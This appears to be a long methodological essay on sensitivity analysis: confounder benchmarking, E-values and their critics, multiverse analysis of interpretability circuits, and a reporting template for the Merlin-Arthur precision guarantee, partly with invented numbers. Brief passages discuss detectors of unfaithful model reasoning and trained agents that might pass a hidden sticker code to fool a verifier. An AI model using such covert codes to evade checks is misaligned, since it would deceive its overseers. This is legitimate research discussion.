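In benchmarking, which some statisticians call calibration, the analyst leaves a measured factor out of the analysis as if it were hidden, calculates how strongly it is linked to the treatment and the outcome, and compares that strength with the breakdown value. *Sensitivity Analysis for Survey Weights* (2022) expresses the comparison as a ratio. A ratio above 1 means that a hidden factor would have to be stronger than the measured one to overturn the result. Because several weak hidden factors can act together, *Nonparametric Sensitivity Analysis for Unobserved Confounding with Survival Outcomes* (2025) also leaves out groups of measured factors and averages over groups of the same size.

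The simplest way to gauge a hidden factor's strength is to leave out a comparable measured factor and see how much the result changes, but this can mislead even when the analyst is right that the two are comparable. *Causal inference and racial bias in policing* (2024) describes a simulation in which a measured factor and a hidden one were identical, yet leaving out the measured factor made the hidden one look weaker than it was. This happens because the analyst calculates the measured factor's strength without accounting for the hidden factor, which distorts the answer.

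Formal benchmarking corrects for this. The analyst assumes that the hidden factor is at most a certain number of times as strong as a named measured factor, after accounting for the other measured factors, and derives the sensitivity parameters from that assumption (*Interpretable sensitivity analysis for the Baron-Kenny approach to mediation with unmeasured confounding*, 2022). In the policing simulation, a formal procedure recovered the correct values.

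Even a correct benchmark puts no limit on the strength of the real hidden factor. *Identification and Semiparametric Estimation of Conditional Means from Aggregate Data* (2025) points out that such a limit requires a strong assumption, roughly that the hidden factor is interchangeable with the measured ones. Researchers tend to measure what they expect to matter, which suggests that the hidden factors are weaker, but they also leave out important factors that are hard to measure. They have to use their knowledge of the field to judge which is more likely. They can justify a low limit if their data are rich, but need a high one if the data lack an obviously important factor.

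### A case with a known answer

Analysts can rarely find out whether a benchmark misled them. Young and Dillon (2026) could do so in *Reevaluating Causal Estimation Methods with Data from a Product Release* because Microsoft switched on a Windows feature for a random subset of devices in an experiment, while letting other users turn it on themselves. The researchers could therefore check their estimates from the voluntary users against the true effect measured in the experiment.

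On a general measure of device performance, devices with the feature scored 0.55 higher than comparable devices without it. After adjustment for device and user characteristics, the difference was 0.21, the same as in the experiment. Yet the sensitivity analysis made this correct estimate look fragile. A hidden factor that explained 1.31% of the remaining variation in both treatment and outcome would reduce the estimate to zero, and one that explained 0.60% would be enough for the confidence interval to reach zero.

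Total device usage was by far the strongest of about 40 measured characteristics, explaining 2.3% of the remaining variation in the outcome and 1.3% in the treatment. The bias depends on the product of the two shares, so device usage is as damaging as a factor that explains 1.7% of each, which is above the threshold.

The 1.31% threshold assumes a correlation of 0.5 between the hidden factor's effects on the treatment and the outcome. A hidden factor causes little bias if it mostly affects adoption of the feature on some devices and performance on others. Young and Dillon emphasise that the correlation for device usage was only 0.10. Under their formula, that correlation raises the threshold from 1.31% to about 6.3%, and a hidden factor exactly like device usage would remove about 28% of the estimate instead of all of it.

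The other outcome was the specific metric that the feature was meant to change. Its robustness value was 74.8%, but the estimated decline was 54%, compared with 43% in the experiment. The measured characteristics were useless as benchmarks, since the best of them explained only about 0.3% of the remaining variation. The researchers therefore used the strength of device usage in the first outcome as the benchmark. A hidden factor that strong would have moved the estimate by about 0.01, roughly a tenth of the actual error.

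Young and Dillon suspect that the company's standard list of characteristics omits whatever drives this metric. The figure of 74.8% gave the correct direction of the effect, which was far too large for a plausible hidden factor to erase, but it did not indicate the effect's size. They recommend assessing the size by testing the estimate against a value that matters for the decision, such as the cost of the treatment.

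### Putting a probability on the threshold

Costa (2026), in *A Bayesian Reinterpretation of Cornfield-Type Sensitivity Analysis*, replaces the comparison with a probability. He models the true risk ratio as the observed one divided by Γ, the distortion from hidden confounding (a different quantity from Rosenbaum's Γ). The analyst supplies a prior distribution, which describes how likely each value of Γ is before seeing the data. Costa uses the upper half of a bell curve for the logarithm of Γ. At his middle setting, a scale of 0.5, distortions above 2 or 3 are unlikely. He reports the probability that Γ is at least as large as the E-value.

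For 11 published associations, the probabilities ranged from 0.004, for an environmental health study with an E-value of 4.25, to about 0.58, for a weak association with back pain. These probabilities are easier to interpret than E-values, but they come largely from the prior. Costa acknowledges that the model is "not identifiable from the data alone". For the environmental study, the prior by itself also gives 0.004.

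The threshold is also too high because an E-value measures each of a confounder's two links, whereas Γ is their combined effect on the risk ratio. An E-value of 4.25 corresponds to an observed ratio of 2.4, so a Γ of 2.4 is enough to erase the association. The table shows how much this matters, using the prior alone and the three scales Costa tried.

| Prior scale | Probability that Γ is at least 4.25 | Probability that Γ is at least 2.4 |
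|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | Almost 0 | 0.04% |
| 0.5 | 0.4% | 8% |
| 1.0 | 15% | 38% |

Costa describes the results for strong associations as stable across priors. With the corrected threshold, the probability of this result ranges from near zero to more than one in three.

If an analyst put the same kind of prior on κ/α, the resulting probability would mostly reflect an arbitrary choice of scale. The probability that κ/α exceeds 5 would be 0.1% with a scale of 0.5, 11% with a scale of 1 and 42% with a scale of 2. Nobody has a record for κ/α comparable to the decades of studies that suggest to doctors how strong confounders usually are.

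### Ways to gauge κ

The methods in this subsection and the next two are proposals for building such a record. Any numbers without a named source are invented.

The most direct way to choose a plausible range for κ is to compute it exactly on small datasets. Wäldchen gives a version of the definition that needs only counts of how many inputs in each class contain each feature. If a hiring record has 11 yes-or-no columns and Merlin shows one at a time, there are 22 possible features and about 4.2 million sets of them, which a computer can check one by one.

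The answer is exact for those records, but it may not hold for larger ones. In the red-pixel example, κ is 6 for pictures with four pixels, 252 for ten and 184,756 for twenty, so shrinking the pictures to make the calculation feasible would understate κ. Counting also fails on a sample of ordinary photographs. If no piece appears in both classes of the sample, every ratio in the definition is zero or undefined, however large κ is in the whole population.

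On larger datasets, an analyst can search for bad sets of features. Since κ is a maximum over all sets, any set gives a lower limit on κ. Suppose a search of the fish-and-fruit pictures finds only three of the six fish. Each of the three appears in a third of the class 1 pictures that contain any of them. Only one class 2 picture contains any of them, and it contains all three. The ratio is 3, so κ is at least 3. The analyst should find the set in one half of the data and measure it in the other, because a set picked as the worst of many usually looks worse in the data used to pick it than it really is.

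If the search finds a set with a ratio above 5 and α is at most 1, the theorem no longer guarantees a precision of 0.9 with the invented scores. Merlin's own features might still be that precise if he never uses that set.

Failing to find a bad set doesn't put an upper limit on κ, and Wäldchen's hardness result makes that failure only weak evidence that κ is small. Merlin might not find a bad set either, but an analyst can rely on that only after searching at least as hard as Merlin does in training.

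Measuring precision directly has a similar limitation. With the invented scores, a measured precision of 0.85 would mean that κ/α is at least 10, but 0.97 would be compatible with any value of κ/α.

An analyst can plant features to create a case where the truth is known. For example, the analyst could start with 1,000 pictures of boats and 1,000 of islands, and put one of 20 fish stickers on each boat picture, using each sticker 50 times, and one of 20 fruit stickers on each island picture in the same way. The analyst could then add all the fish stickers to 50 island pictures and all the fruit stickers to 50 boat pictures. Every sticker would now be on 50 pictures in each class, so its precision would be 0.5. Even so, Merlin could use fish for boats and fruit for islands with perfect completeness, and Morgana could fool Arthur on only 5% of the pictures. An analyst who assumed that κ and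 α were both 1 would report a guaranteed precision of 0.95. With the planted κ of 20, the guarantee is 0.5, which is the true precision.

The researchers would then train Merlin and Arthur on these pictures. If the two use the stickers as a code, computational difficulty does not protect against codes this simple. If they use hulls and palm trees instead, that may only be because those were easier to learn, so a harder test would penalise Merlin for sending them. The stickers also test the search for bad sets. A search that misses them deserves little trust, though one that finds them could still miss a subtler natural set.

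Knowing how the data arose can also help, because κ is large only if some inputs hold far more of the relevant features than others. If the features are single words, an analyst can look for such inputs among web pages stuffed with keywords to attract search engines. A large κ is less plausible in a collection of short messages of similar length.

### Ways to gauge α

An analyst can measure α only if they know which pictures contain one of Merlin's features. If they don't, they can give Morgana more computing time and check whether her success rate keeps rising. Wäldchen and colleagues suggest giving her more iterations or starting points than Merlin.

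Suppose a picture has 784 possible pieces, exactly one of which fools Arthur, and Morgana tries pieces at random. She finds it 12% of the time with 100 tries, 72% with 1,000 and 99.8% with 5,000. The curve levels off because she almost always finds the one piece that works. With a billion possible pieces, the curve would also look flat, because her success rate would stay close to zero at all three numbers of tries. In the subset-sum example, it might stay flat for any feasible amount of search. A plateau is better evidence if several different search methods reach the same one.

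The analyst can measure α for stickers because she knows where they are. Suppose an Arthur built to accept the sticker code always gets the right answer from Merlin, and Morgana fools him on 40 of the 50 islands with fish stickers and on at least 40 of the 50 boats with fruit stickers. Then α is 0.8 for this code. α could be much lower for natural features that are harder to find in a crowded picture.

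### Past shifts as a guide to the next one

A company that has released earlier versions of a system can compare each version's test set with the inputs it received after release. If night photographs made up 20% of a test set and 30% of the deployed data, Λ was at least 1.5. It may have been higher, because the photographs may also have changed in ways that nobody recorded. If the company can label some of the deployed inputs, it can measure the change in the error rate directly.

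*Sensitivity Analysis in the Generalization of Experimental Results* (2022) applies formal benchmarking to a similar problem, applying an experiment's result to a different population. Researchers weight the participants to resemble the new population, then recalculate the weights without one measured characteristic to see how much they change. A company could weight its test photographs by time of day, weather and camera, then weight them again without using the camera. The change in the estimated error rate would suggest how much an unrecorded characteristic of similar importance might change the estimate.

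For Merlin's features, Wäldchen and colleagues measure a more specific shift, the change in the probability of a class among pictures that contain a given feature. If 90% of test pictures with a patch of water show boats but only 40% of deployed pictures do, the shift for that feature is 0.5. They prove that each feature Merlin sends is either informative or misrepresented in the test data. An auditor could therefore collect new pictures that contain Merlin's most common features and count how many belong to each class, if those features recur.

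A short record of past shifts supports only a modest claim about the next one. If the next shift is another draw from the same process as the last five, it has a one-in-six chance of being larger than all of them. A new group of customers, or someone deliberately looking for failures, could produce a shift unlike any in the record.

### Auditing the assumptions of a theorem

Some theorems rest on assumptions that researchers can test on the data they have. Mohammad, Shammo and colleagues (2026) did this in *SIFT*, which studies detectors that judge whether a language model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer. A good detector should give the same verdict after a harmless change, such as a paraphrase. One of the paper's theorems gives a minimum rate at which a detector will change its verdict if it responds to an irrelevant feature, such as text length.

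The theorem assumes that the detector's score responds almost linearly to small changes in the feature (local sensitivity), that the changes go up as often as down (symmetry), and that their size is unrelated to how close the score was to the cut-off (independence). Mohammad and colleagues calculated a measure of how far each assumption fails and set a limit for that measure.

| Harmless change | Local sensitivity | Symmetry | Independence |
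|---|---|---|---|
| Reordered steps | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Different hint format | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Paraphrase | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| More or less reasoning time | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| Different language | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| Different model family | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.17 |
| Limit | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.20 |

The weakest case is a change of model family, where Mohammad and colleagues report that local sensitivity fails and call the theorem's bound approximate. They also write that symmetry holds everywhere, but its value of 0.06 is above their own limit. The test of independence is incomplete because it measures only correlation, and uncorrelated quantities can still be dependent.

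A pass mark also does not show how much a failure matters. Under symmetry, half of the changes push the score towards the cut-off, so the bound contains a factor of one half. If 0.06 means that 53% of the changes go one way and 47% the other, the factor falls to 0.47 at worst, which lowers the bound by 6%. That is small compared with the looseness of the bound itself. With text length as the irrelevant feature, the two detectors the researchers checked changed their verdicts 8.5 and 14.8 times as often as the bound's minimum.

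The paper describes its data inconsistently, so it is unclear how widely the audit applies. The main text lists eight model architectures, including two available only through an online service, but the appendix on limitations describes only two models, each with fewer than two billion parameters.

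## What to report alongside a guarantee

Mohammad and colleagues stated their theorem's assumptions and tested them. Most research on the internals of AI models gives readers much less of this information. Lin and Liu searched published papers for stated assumptions and found few. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) measured how much an explanation depends on settings the analyst happened to choose.

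### Missing assumptions

Lin and Liu began with ten papers on mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model's internal parts produce its behaviour. For each paper, one coder recorded whether the abstract makes a causal claim, whether the main text states the assumptions behind that claim, whether the researchers tested any of them, and whether the paper uses a validation score such as faithfulness in place of the assumptions.

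None of the ten papers had a dedicated section on identification assumptions, the conditions under which the evidence would establish the causal claim. Six discussed some assumptions in passing and four stated none. Three included a partial sensitivity analysis, but none included a test that could have refuted an assumption. Five used a validation score as causal support without separately stating their assumptions, and three did so in part. Only two separated the score from the assumptions, and both mainly aimed to show how such scores can fail.

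The usual evidence for each type of method leaves a different gap.

| Method | Evidence usually reported | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Activation patching (swapping activity between inputs) | The output changes | The effect may run through a parallel path that is normally dormant |
| Steering with a sparse autoencoder | Behaviour changes when researchers turn up a feature | A different dictionary might divide the same activity into other features |
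| Causal abstraction (matching activity to the variables of a simpler program) | A high alignment score | The search may have found a spurious match |
| Probing with ablation (finding a concept in the activity, then removing it) | Removal changes the behaviour, or doesn't | If nothing changes, the concept may be spread across many neurons instead of absent |

Two people separately coded each paper in a larger sample of 30 and again found no dedicated section. They disagreed on whether seven of the papers gave a validation score in place of assumptions. The count is 19 if every disagreement is settled in the paper's favour and 26 if every one is settled against it. By the lower count, all six papers on sparse autoencoders did this, but only two of the seven on activation patching did. Lin and Liu suggest that well-known failures of patching have made researchers in that area more careful.

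These counts are weak evidence about the field. Lin and Liu chose the ten papers deliberately, and say that the results don't estimate how common the problem is. The coders of the larger sample saw only each paper's title, abstract, venue, year and type of method. An abstract rarely shows whether a paper has a section on assumptions, so finding no such section in 30 papers adds little to finding none in ten. Lin and Liu nevertheless call it their robust result. The count of 19 to 26 could be too high, since some of those papers may discuss their assumptions in the main text.

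Agreement between the coders was also low. They agreed on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions 57% of the time, with a kappa of 0.26, where 0 is agreement no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Lin and Liu read this as a sign that papers don't state their assumptions clearly. That may be part of the reason, but people who have read only the abstracts would probably disagree even if the papers were clear.

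In 2023, Wang and colleagues published a well-known circuit for completing sentences that contain two names, but they didn't state the assumptions under which patching would identify that circuit. A year later, Makelov and colleagues showed that patching can produce the expected change in behaviour through a direction that the model doesn't normally use. If Wang and colleagues had listed the assumption that patching activates no parallel path, readers would have known what to check.

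### Five requirements and three objections

Lin and Liu want conferences to add five requirements to their submission checklists:

1. State in the abstract whether the paper makes a causal claim.
2. If it does, name the strategy that supports the claim, such as activation patching.
3. List the assumptions in a numbered section, and say what each one asserts, why it is plausible and what evidence supports it.
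4. For each core assumption, provide a test that could refute it, a sensitivity analysis, or a statement of what finding would count against it.
5. Explain how the conclusions change if the main assumptions fail.

Sensitivity analysis is the only option under the fourth requirement when an assumption is untestable in the strict sense, meaning that no finding in the available data would count against it. The fifth requirement is easy to meet with a vague sentence, such as "the circuit may be incomplete". A breakdown value is more useful because it specifies how large a violation of the assumption would invalidate the guarantee.

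One objection is that mechanistic interpretability is engineering and makes no causal claims. Lin and Liu reply that researchers who describe their results without causal language would be exempt. This seems too generous, because an engineer who edits a component to change a model's behaviour relies on a causal claim, even if the paper avoids causal language.

Another objection is that the field is too young for formal rules. They reply that the protocol imposes no particular theory of causation and only requires researchers to write down the assumptions their methods already depend on.

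The third objection is that researchers will paste in boilerplate. Lin and Liu propose that reviewers separate substantive assumptions and tests from perfunctory ones, and they supply templates for each method. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) share the worry in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*. They want the field to develop auditing guidelines but to keep them minimal and continue revising them, because passing a checklist can create "a false sense of rigor". They also propose a public system that traces each claim to the assumptions and experiments it depends on and stays open to criticism after publication. Boilerplate remains a risk, but a bound is harder to copy from another paper than a paragraph of caveats, because the bound has to follow from the new paper's own measurements.

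### Would a second analyst make the same claim?

Mahale starts from the EU's AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk AI systems to prepare technical documentation. The European Commission's *Annex IV* page lists what the documentation must contain, including "the general logic of the AI system" and the measures that help users interpret the system's outputs. The list doesn't mention circuits, but Mahale regards interpretability research as the obvious source of such evidence. The duties don't apply yet. For stand-alone systems such as hiring tools, their start date has moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the legal news site Mondaq. The amending regulation, which the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces, keeps the Annex IV list as a minimum but lets smaller firms use a simplified form.

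If a company files an explanation, a second competent analyst with the same system and tool should be able to file a compatible one. Mahale tested this on GPT-2 Small and the two-name task. He varied seven choices: the discovery objective, how to replace activity outside the circuit, where the replacement values come from, the evaluation metric, the size threshold, the prompt wording and the random seed. Every option came from a published implementation. He fixed the plan and the pass marks in advance, and drafted one abstract for each possible outcome.

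The plan had 18,480 combinations, or specifications. One discovery objective crashed every time, which left 15,840. No circuit met the size threshold in 8,279 of these, and the remaining 7,561 produced a claim.

A fixed program turned each circuit into one of nine possible claims about where the behaviour is located (early, middle or late layers) and how many components it involves (sparse, moderate or distributed). The two most common claims contradict each other about the same model doing the same task. "Early layers, distributed" came from 41.1% of the specifications, and "late layers, sparse" came from 28.5%.

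Mahale's main measure is the probability that two randomly chosen specifications give different claims. If claim $c$ has a share $p_c$ of the specifications, this probability is approximately

$$F = 1-\sum_c p_c^2.$$

It came to 73.2%. With nine claims, the highest possible value is 88.9%.

He also proposes a rule for when a claim is stable enough to file. The analyst declares every defensible setting in advance, publishes the program that turns circuits into claims, and calculates the share of the most common claim. At a tolerance of $\alpha$ (unrelated to Morgana's success rate), that share must be at least $1-\alpha$. Mahale tried tolerances of 5%, 10% and 20%. A share of 41.1% fails all three, since even the loosest requires 80%. The rule is his own, and the Annex IV list has no stability threshold.

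His two pass marks are not quite consistent. He set a limit of 20% on the probability that two claims differ. But the filing rule allows the most common claim to have a share as low as 80%, and at that share two specifications give different claims between 32% and 36% of the time. A standards body would have to decide which mark to use.

### What is left after the controls

Holding a single setting fixed did not solve the problem.

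| Control | Pairs with different claims |
|---|---|
| None | 73.2% |
| Same random seed | 73.1% |
| Same way of replacing activity | 70.1% |
| Same evaluation metric | 59.4% |
| Circuit size left out of the claim | 57.3% |
| Size left out, and circuits compared only with others of the same size | 27.1% |

The last row is the strictest control, which reduces the claim to early, middle or late layers. Mahale points out that 27.1% is still above his 20% limit. Random circuits matched for size gave different claims in 38.2% of pairs, so the discovery methods do find something.

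The 27% average hides a large difference between big and small circuits. Every circuit with 10,000 connections gave the same claim, and so did every circuit with 5,000. This stability means little, because even a random circuit that large touches every component and so can produce only one claim. Mahale's table by size can be used to recalculate the rate for full claims, which include how many components are involved. With size held fixed, full claims differ in 27.5% of pairs, or about 45% if the two largest sizes are left out.

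The small circuits are a problem for the opposite reason. A third of the circuits have only ten connections, and accuracy at the low end of the range is about 51%. A competent analyst would be unlikely to report an explanation that is right only half the time, so some of these specifications stop being defensible once their results are known. Dropping them would probably not save the claim, though. Accuracy rises with size, yet full claims still differed in 51% of pairs at 1,000 connections and 57% at 2,000.

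A stronger objection is that differing claims might describe one mechanism in different ways, since Bayat Makou and colleagues found that circuits with different connections can carry out the same computation. The median pair of Mahale's circuits shares just 4% of its connections. To test whether the circuits also behave differently, he checked whether they get the same examples right. They agreed on 60% of examples, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.015. He takes this as proof that the circuits aren't interchangeable.

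The test is less decisive than he suggests. Two circuits that are each right 95% of the time agree on about nine examples in ten even if their errors are unrelated, and kappa is then zero. Such circuits could still share a mechanism and differ only in which few examples they miss. Circuits that are right half the time may have a low kappa because neither does the task. Bayat Makou and colleagues had more direct evidence, because they tried connections from one group of words on another and swapped internal activity between the groups. Nobody has run those tests on Mahale's circuits.

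The study covers one model and one task, and Mahale says so prominently. A replication on Pythia-160m, which has a different architecture, was planned but had not run when he published. He also calls 73.2% a lower bound for the field because the software omits some defensible methods. That doesn't follow, since adding methods that agree with the most common claim would lower the figure.

### Varying a setting and relaxing an assumption

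Statisticians call an exercise like Mahale's a multiverse analysis, in which the analyst runs every defensible version and reports all the results. *Which Covariates to Adjust for?* (2025) distinguishes this from sensitivity analysis. An analyst can run the circuit search with each of two metrics and see both results, but can't rerun a test with κ set to 10.

A result can be stable under every setting and still be wrong. *A Multiverse of Good and Bad Controls* (Okubo, 2026) demonstrates this in a simulation with ten candidate control variables, which allow 1,024 possible analyses. When the analyst's causal account was correct, the estimates were right on average, and about 95% of the confidence intervals contained the true effect. When Okubo added a hidden confounder, the estimates shifted by 0.20 and practically none of the intervals contained the true effect, yet the internal diagnostics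 didn't change. All the analyses lacked the same variable, so comparing them could not reveal its absence. Similarly, trying other settings for a circuit search may not reveal that every ship in the photographs is on water.

A guarantee that survives a sensitivity analysis can also depend on a training setting, such as the random seed. Suppose a trained Merlin, Morgana and Arthur have a guaranteed precision of 0.8 for any κ/α up to 17. That guarantee covers only one training run. With another seed, Merlin might select palm trees instead of hulls, and the new features could have an equally good guarantee. The selected features would be informative in both runs, but we could no longer claim that the classifier relies on hulls regardless of the seed.

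Disagreement between settings does not always mean that a conclusion is fragile. Okubo reanalysed whether union membership raises wages. Across all specifications, the average estimate was only 1.05 times its total uncertainty, below the usual standard of 2, and one estimate in five was negative. Much of this spread came from an old dispute about whether occupation and industry influence union membership or membership influences them. Okubo wrote down several rival causal accounts and sorted the specifications by the account that would justify them. Under each of the six accounts that allow the effect to be estimated using control variables, it was positive and statistically significant. A seventh account, in which occupation plays both roles at different times, allows no such estimate from these data.

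Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman, in *What's a multiverse good for anyway?*, describe the mistake of expecting the same answer from analyses that don't share an estimand. Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021), in *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse*, offer a framework for deciding which analyses are equivalent enough to compare.

This matters for Mahale's results because evaluation metrics can measure different things. Sufficiency measures how well the circuit works alone, and comprehensiveness measures how much the model loses without it. If the model has backup components, a circuit can score well on sufficiency and badly on comprehensiveness. Two analysts who use different metrics may therefore both be right about different questions. The choice of metric can explain only part of the disagreement, since claims still differed in 59.4% of pairs when the metric was the same.

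The most common result isn't necessarily the most likely one. Rohrer and colleagues warn against treating the share of analyses that agree as a probability, since some analyses may be less credible than others and many are nearly identical. They discuss a stricter reading, in which any result that a justified analysis produces remains possible. Under that reading, all nine of Mahale's claims would remain open, much like the many explanations that Méloux and colleagues found for one small network.

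The share also depends on who draws up the list of settings. *CIRCUS* counts how often each connection survives across a set of configurations, with the same caveat that the frequency applies only to that set. Under Mahale's filing rule, the company filing the claim also declares the settings. In his data, a company that defended only circuits with 10,000 connections would pass with a share of 100%. His rule does require a citation for each setting, which limits this kind of selection but doesn't prevent it.

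An analyst can combine the two exercises by calculating a breakdown value under each setting. Three training runs that differ only in their soundness errors might have breakdown values of 10, 5 and 2.5, as in the earlier table. Reporting only the first would be misleading, unless the analyst chose that run using a rule set before seeing the test scores.

### A reporting template

The nine-entry template below would fit on one page. It is a proposal based on the methods described so far, not a published standard. The example uses the Merlin-Arthur guarantee and the invented scores from earlier. Merlin sends one fixed-size cutout of a handwritten digit, taken from one of 784 possible positions. Morgana tries every position, so α is at least 1 and only κ is unknown.

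| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | The average precision of Merlin's cutouts is at least 0.9 in the population that the test pictures came from. |
| Measured quantities | Completeness error 5% and soundness error 1%, on 10,000 test pictures per class. The upper limits are 5.5% and 1.25%, with 95% confidence in all the limits together. |
| Assumption, and why nobody can check it | κ is small. It is a maximum over more sets of features than anyone can search, and it depends on the whole population of pictures. |
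| Sensitivity parameter | κ, which is 1 in the best case. |
| Bound as a function of the parameter | $0.945-\dfrac{0.0125\,\kappa}{0.945+0.0125\,\kappa}$ |
| Breakdown value | 3.6 for a precision of 0.9, and 13 for 0.8. |
| Plausible range, with reasons | At least 2.5, because a search found a set of features with that ratio (an invented result). No evidence supports an upper limit below 784. |
| No-assumption bound | 0.03, at κ = 784. |
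| Left unvaried | The training run, the size of the cutout, the pair of digits, and the population, which may differ from the pictures the system receives in use. |

A one-sentence summary could read, "Average precision is at least 0.9 if κ is below 3.6; κ is at least 2.5, and we cannot rule out much higher values." This is less impressive than "guaranteed precision of 0.93", which the same measurements give at κ = 1, but developers can see from it what to work on. They could look for a reason κ must be small, or redesign the system so that κ matters less. For example, limiting Merlin to 16 fixed tiles would raise the no-assumption bound from 0.03 to 0.77 if the scores stayed the same.

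Researchers should set the claim and the plausible range before calculating the breakdown value. Otherwise they may be tempted to choose a range that ends just below that value. In his reporting protocol for observational studies, Okubo asks researchers to register their rival causal accounts in advance, including the least favourable one they could defend. For κ, the equivalent would be to name the worst kind of crowding that could plausibly occur in the data and state the guarantee at the corresponding value of κ.

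The last entry, which is the easiest to neglect, should cover settings the analyst never changed and assumptions the parameter doesn't represent. A single parameter can also hide variation. *Confounding Heterogeneity in Multivariate Sensitivity Analysis for Observational Studies* (2026) concerns studies of one treatment and several outcomes. Different hidden factors may affect each outcome, in which case widely used one-parameter methods may misstate how sensitive a conclusion is. In the example above, κ is the worse of two values, one for each digit. If only one digit has crowded features, reporting both values would show which explanations to distrust.

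Some guarantees won't supply every entry. The certificate in *Certified Circuits*, for example, doesn't bound a circuit's accuracy. If the claim is about accuracy on new photographs, the analyst should enter "none" for the bound and list any accuracy figures with the measured quantities.

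## How a robustness figure can give false assurance

A breakdown value is short enough to quote without the rest of the template, and anyone who sees it alone may take it as proof that a result is sound. Epidemiologists already use a similar number, the E-value. It measures how strong a hidden factor's links to the exposure and the outcome would need to be, if both were equally strong, to explain away a result. VanderWeele and Ding named it in *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research* (2017), which had more than 1,400 citations within about four years.

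### What researchers did with 516 E-values

For *Use of E-values for addressing confounding in observational studies* (2020), Blum, Tan and Ioannidis searched the literature up to the end of 2018 and found 87 papers with 516 E-values for original data. Only 14 of the papers concluded that confounding probably threatened a main conclusion, and only seven of those named a possible confounder. The E-values hardly differed between results whose authors worried about confounding and those whose authors dismissed it. The last column below gives the risk ratio that would produce each median E-value.

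| Authors' view of confounding | E-values | Median E-value | Equivalent risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely to affect the result | 43 | 1.88 | 1.28 |
| Unlikely to affect the result | 348 | 1.82 | 1.25 |
| No comment | 125 | 2.02 | 1.34 |

Careful authors might reach opposite conclusions from the same E-value, so the overlap alone doesn't show poor judgment. A value of 1.8, for example, could be reassuring in a field where all known confounders are weak and worrying in another. But only 19 of the 87 papers compared their E-values with the strength of confounders expected in their field, which helps readers judge whether a value is large or small.

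Some authors use a fixed threshold instead. *State Trends of Cannabis Liberalization as a Causal Driver*, a study of testicular cancer rates, describes an E-value of 1.25 as the usual minimum for a "putatively causal relationship". A risk ratio of just 1.04 reaches that threshold. The E-value's developers have never proposed a cut-off.

The review *Glucagon-like peptide-1 receptor agonists and advanced liver outcomes in type 2 diabetes* is more careful with its E-values. It reports 1.63 for the estimate and about 1.16 for the confidence limit, calls the second only modestly robust, and warns against treating either as evidence of causality.

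### What the critics object to

The first objection is that the E-value adds almost nothing to the risk ratio. For ratios above 2, it is within 0.1 of twice the ratio, minus one half, so it inherits every weakness of the ratio. *Limitations and misinterpretations of E-values for sensitivity analyses of observational studies* (Ioannidis, Tan and Blum, 2019) mentions two of these, selective reporting and the choice of which exposures to compare. Suppose each daily drink multiplies the risk of a disease by 1.2. The E-value is 1.69 for one drink against none, but 4.41 for five drinks against none. Heavy drinkers probably also differ more from abstainers in other ways, so the higher E-value does not necessarily mean that the finding is more robust.

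They also worry that automation gives researchers an excuse not to think about confounding. A website and a software package calculate E-values, and Andrade (2026), in *The E-Value in Regression*, still presents the E-value to psychiatrists as easy to apply.

Another objection is that the E-value formula leaves out what researchers already know about a confounder. If they know that they failed to measure smoking, for example, they can look up how common smoking is and how strongly it affects the outcome. MacLehose and colleagues called it "irresponsible" to calculate an E-value for a known confounder without using such information. They called calculating one for confounders that nobody suspects "unwarranted paranoia", because they knew of no history of such confounders completely overturning plausible findings in epidemiology.

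Critics have also raised opposite objections to the E-value. Ioannidis and colleagues feared that it makes results look too safe, since dozens of weak unmeasured factors might together be very strong. Greenland feared that it makes results look too fragile, since adjusting for age and sex also removes some of the confounding from unmeasured factors related to age and sex. Sjölander and Greenland (2022), in *Are E-values too optimistic or too pessimistic?*, argue that both objections are right.

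Researchers used records of 288,253 Swedish cancer patients to study whether people who had taken certain painkillers before their cancer diagnosis were more likely to receive a psychiatric diagnosis afterwards. For the simulation, they assumed that 14 recorded characteristics were the only confounders. With all 14 in the analysis, the risk ratio was 1.15, which they treated as the true value. They then hid the characteristics and calculated the links that an analyst would normally have to guess.

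With all 14 characteristics left out of the analysis, the observed ratio was 1.24 and its E-value was 1.79. The characteristics' actual links to the exposure and the outcome were far stronger than that, at 9.9 and 261. With these values, the bounding factor shows only that the true ratio is at least 0.13, although the observed ratio was just 7% too high. Including the five most influential characteristics reduced the error to below 1%, but the lower bound was still only 0.70. It didn't rise above 1 until the analysis included 11 of the 14.

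The E-value was also higher for the confounded analysis (1.79) than for the correct one (1.57). Confounding had inflated the risk ratio, which raised the E-value.

An invented example shows how the links can be so strong when the bias is small. Suppose ten independent yes-or-no factors each multiply the risk by 1.5, and each is present in 30% of exposed people and 25% of unexposed people. Together they distort the risk ratio by a factor of 1.25. But the method compares people who have all ten factors with people who have none. This makes the outcome link 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58, and the exposure link about 6.2, so the bounding factor is 5.7. The actual distortion is much smaller because only about six exposed people in a million have all ten factors.

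These factors could fully explain an observed ratio of 1.24, even though each individual link is well below the E-value of 1.79. An analyst who considered the factors one at a time would be too confident. If the observed ratio were 2.29, the E-value would be 4, and an analyst who knew the combined links were 6.2 and 58 might abandon the finding, even though the true ratio would still be about 1.8.

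### The developers' defence

VanderWeele and Mathur (2020), in *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values*, accept that Blum and colleagues documented real misuse, but point to another result from the same study. Blum and colleagues had matched 69 of the E-value papers with papers from the same journal issues that reported no E-values, and 52 of these comparison papers didn't comment on unmeasured confounding. VanderWeele and Mathur call this troubling, and say they would also count it as a success if the debate led researchers to use more thorough methods.

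They also say the E-value was never meant to stand alone, and that its size has to be judged in light of the exposure, the outcome and the factors already in the analysis. They ask authors to name the confounders that worry them and to compare the E-value with the measured links between other factors and the outcome. They want an E-value for the confidence limit as well, which 33 of the 87 papers had left out. The results whose authors dismissed confounding did look somewhat stronger on that measure, with a median of 1.49 compared with 1.28.

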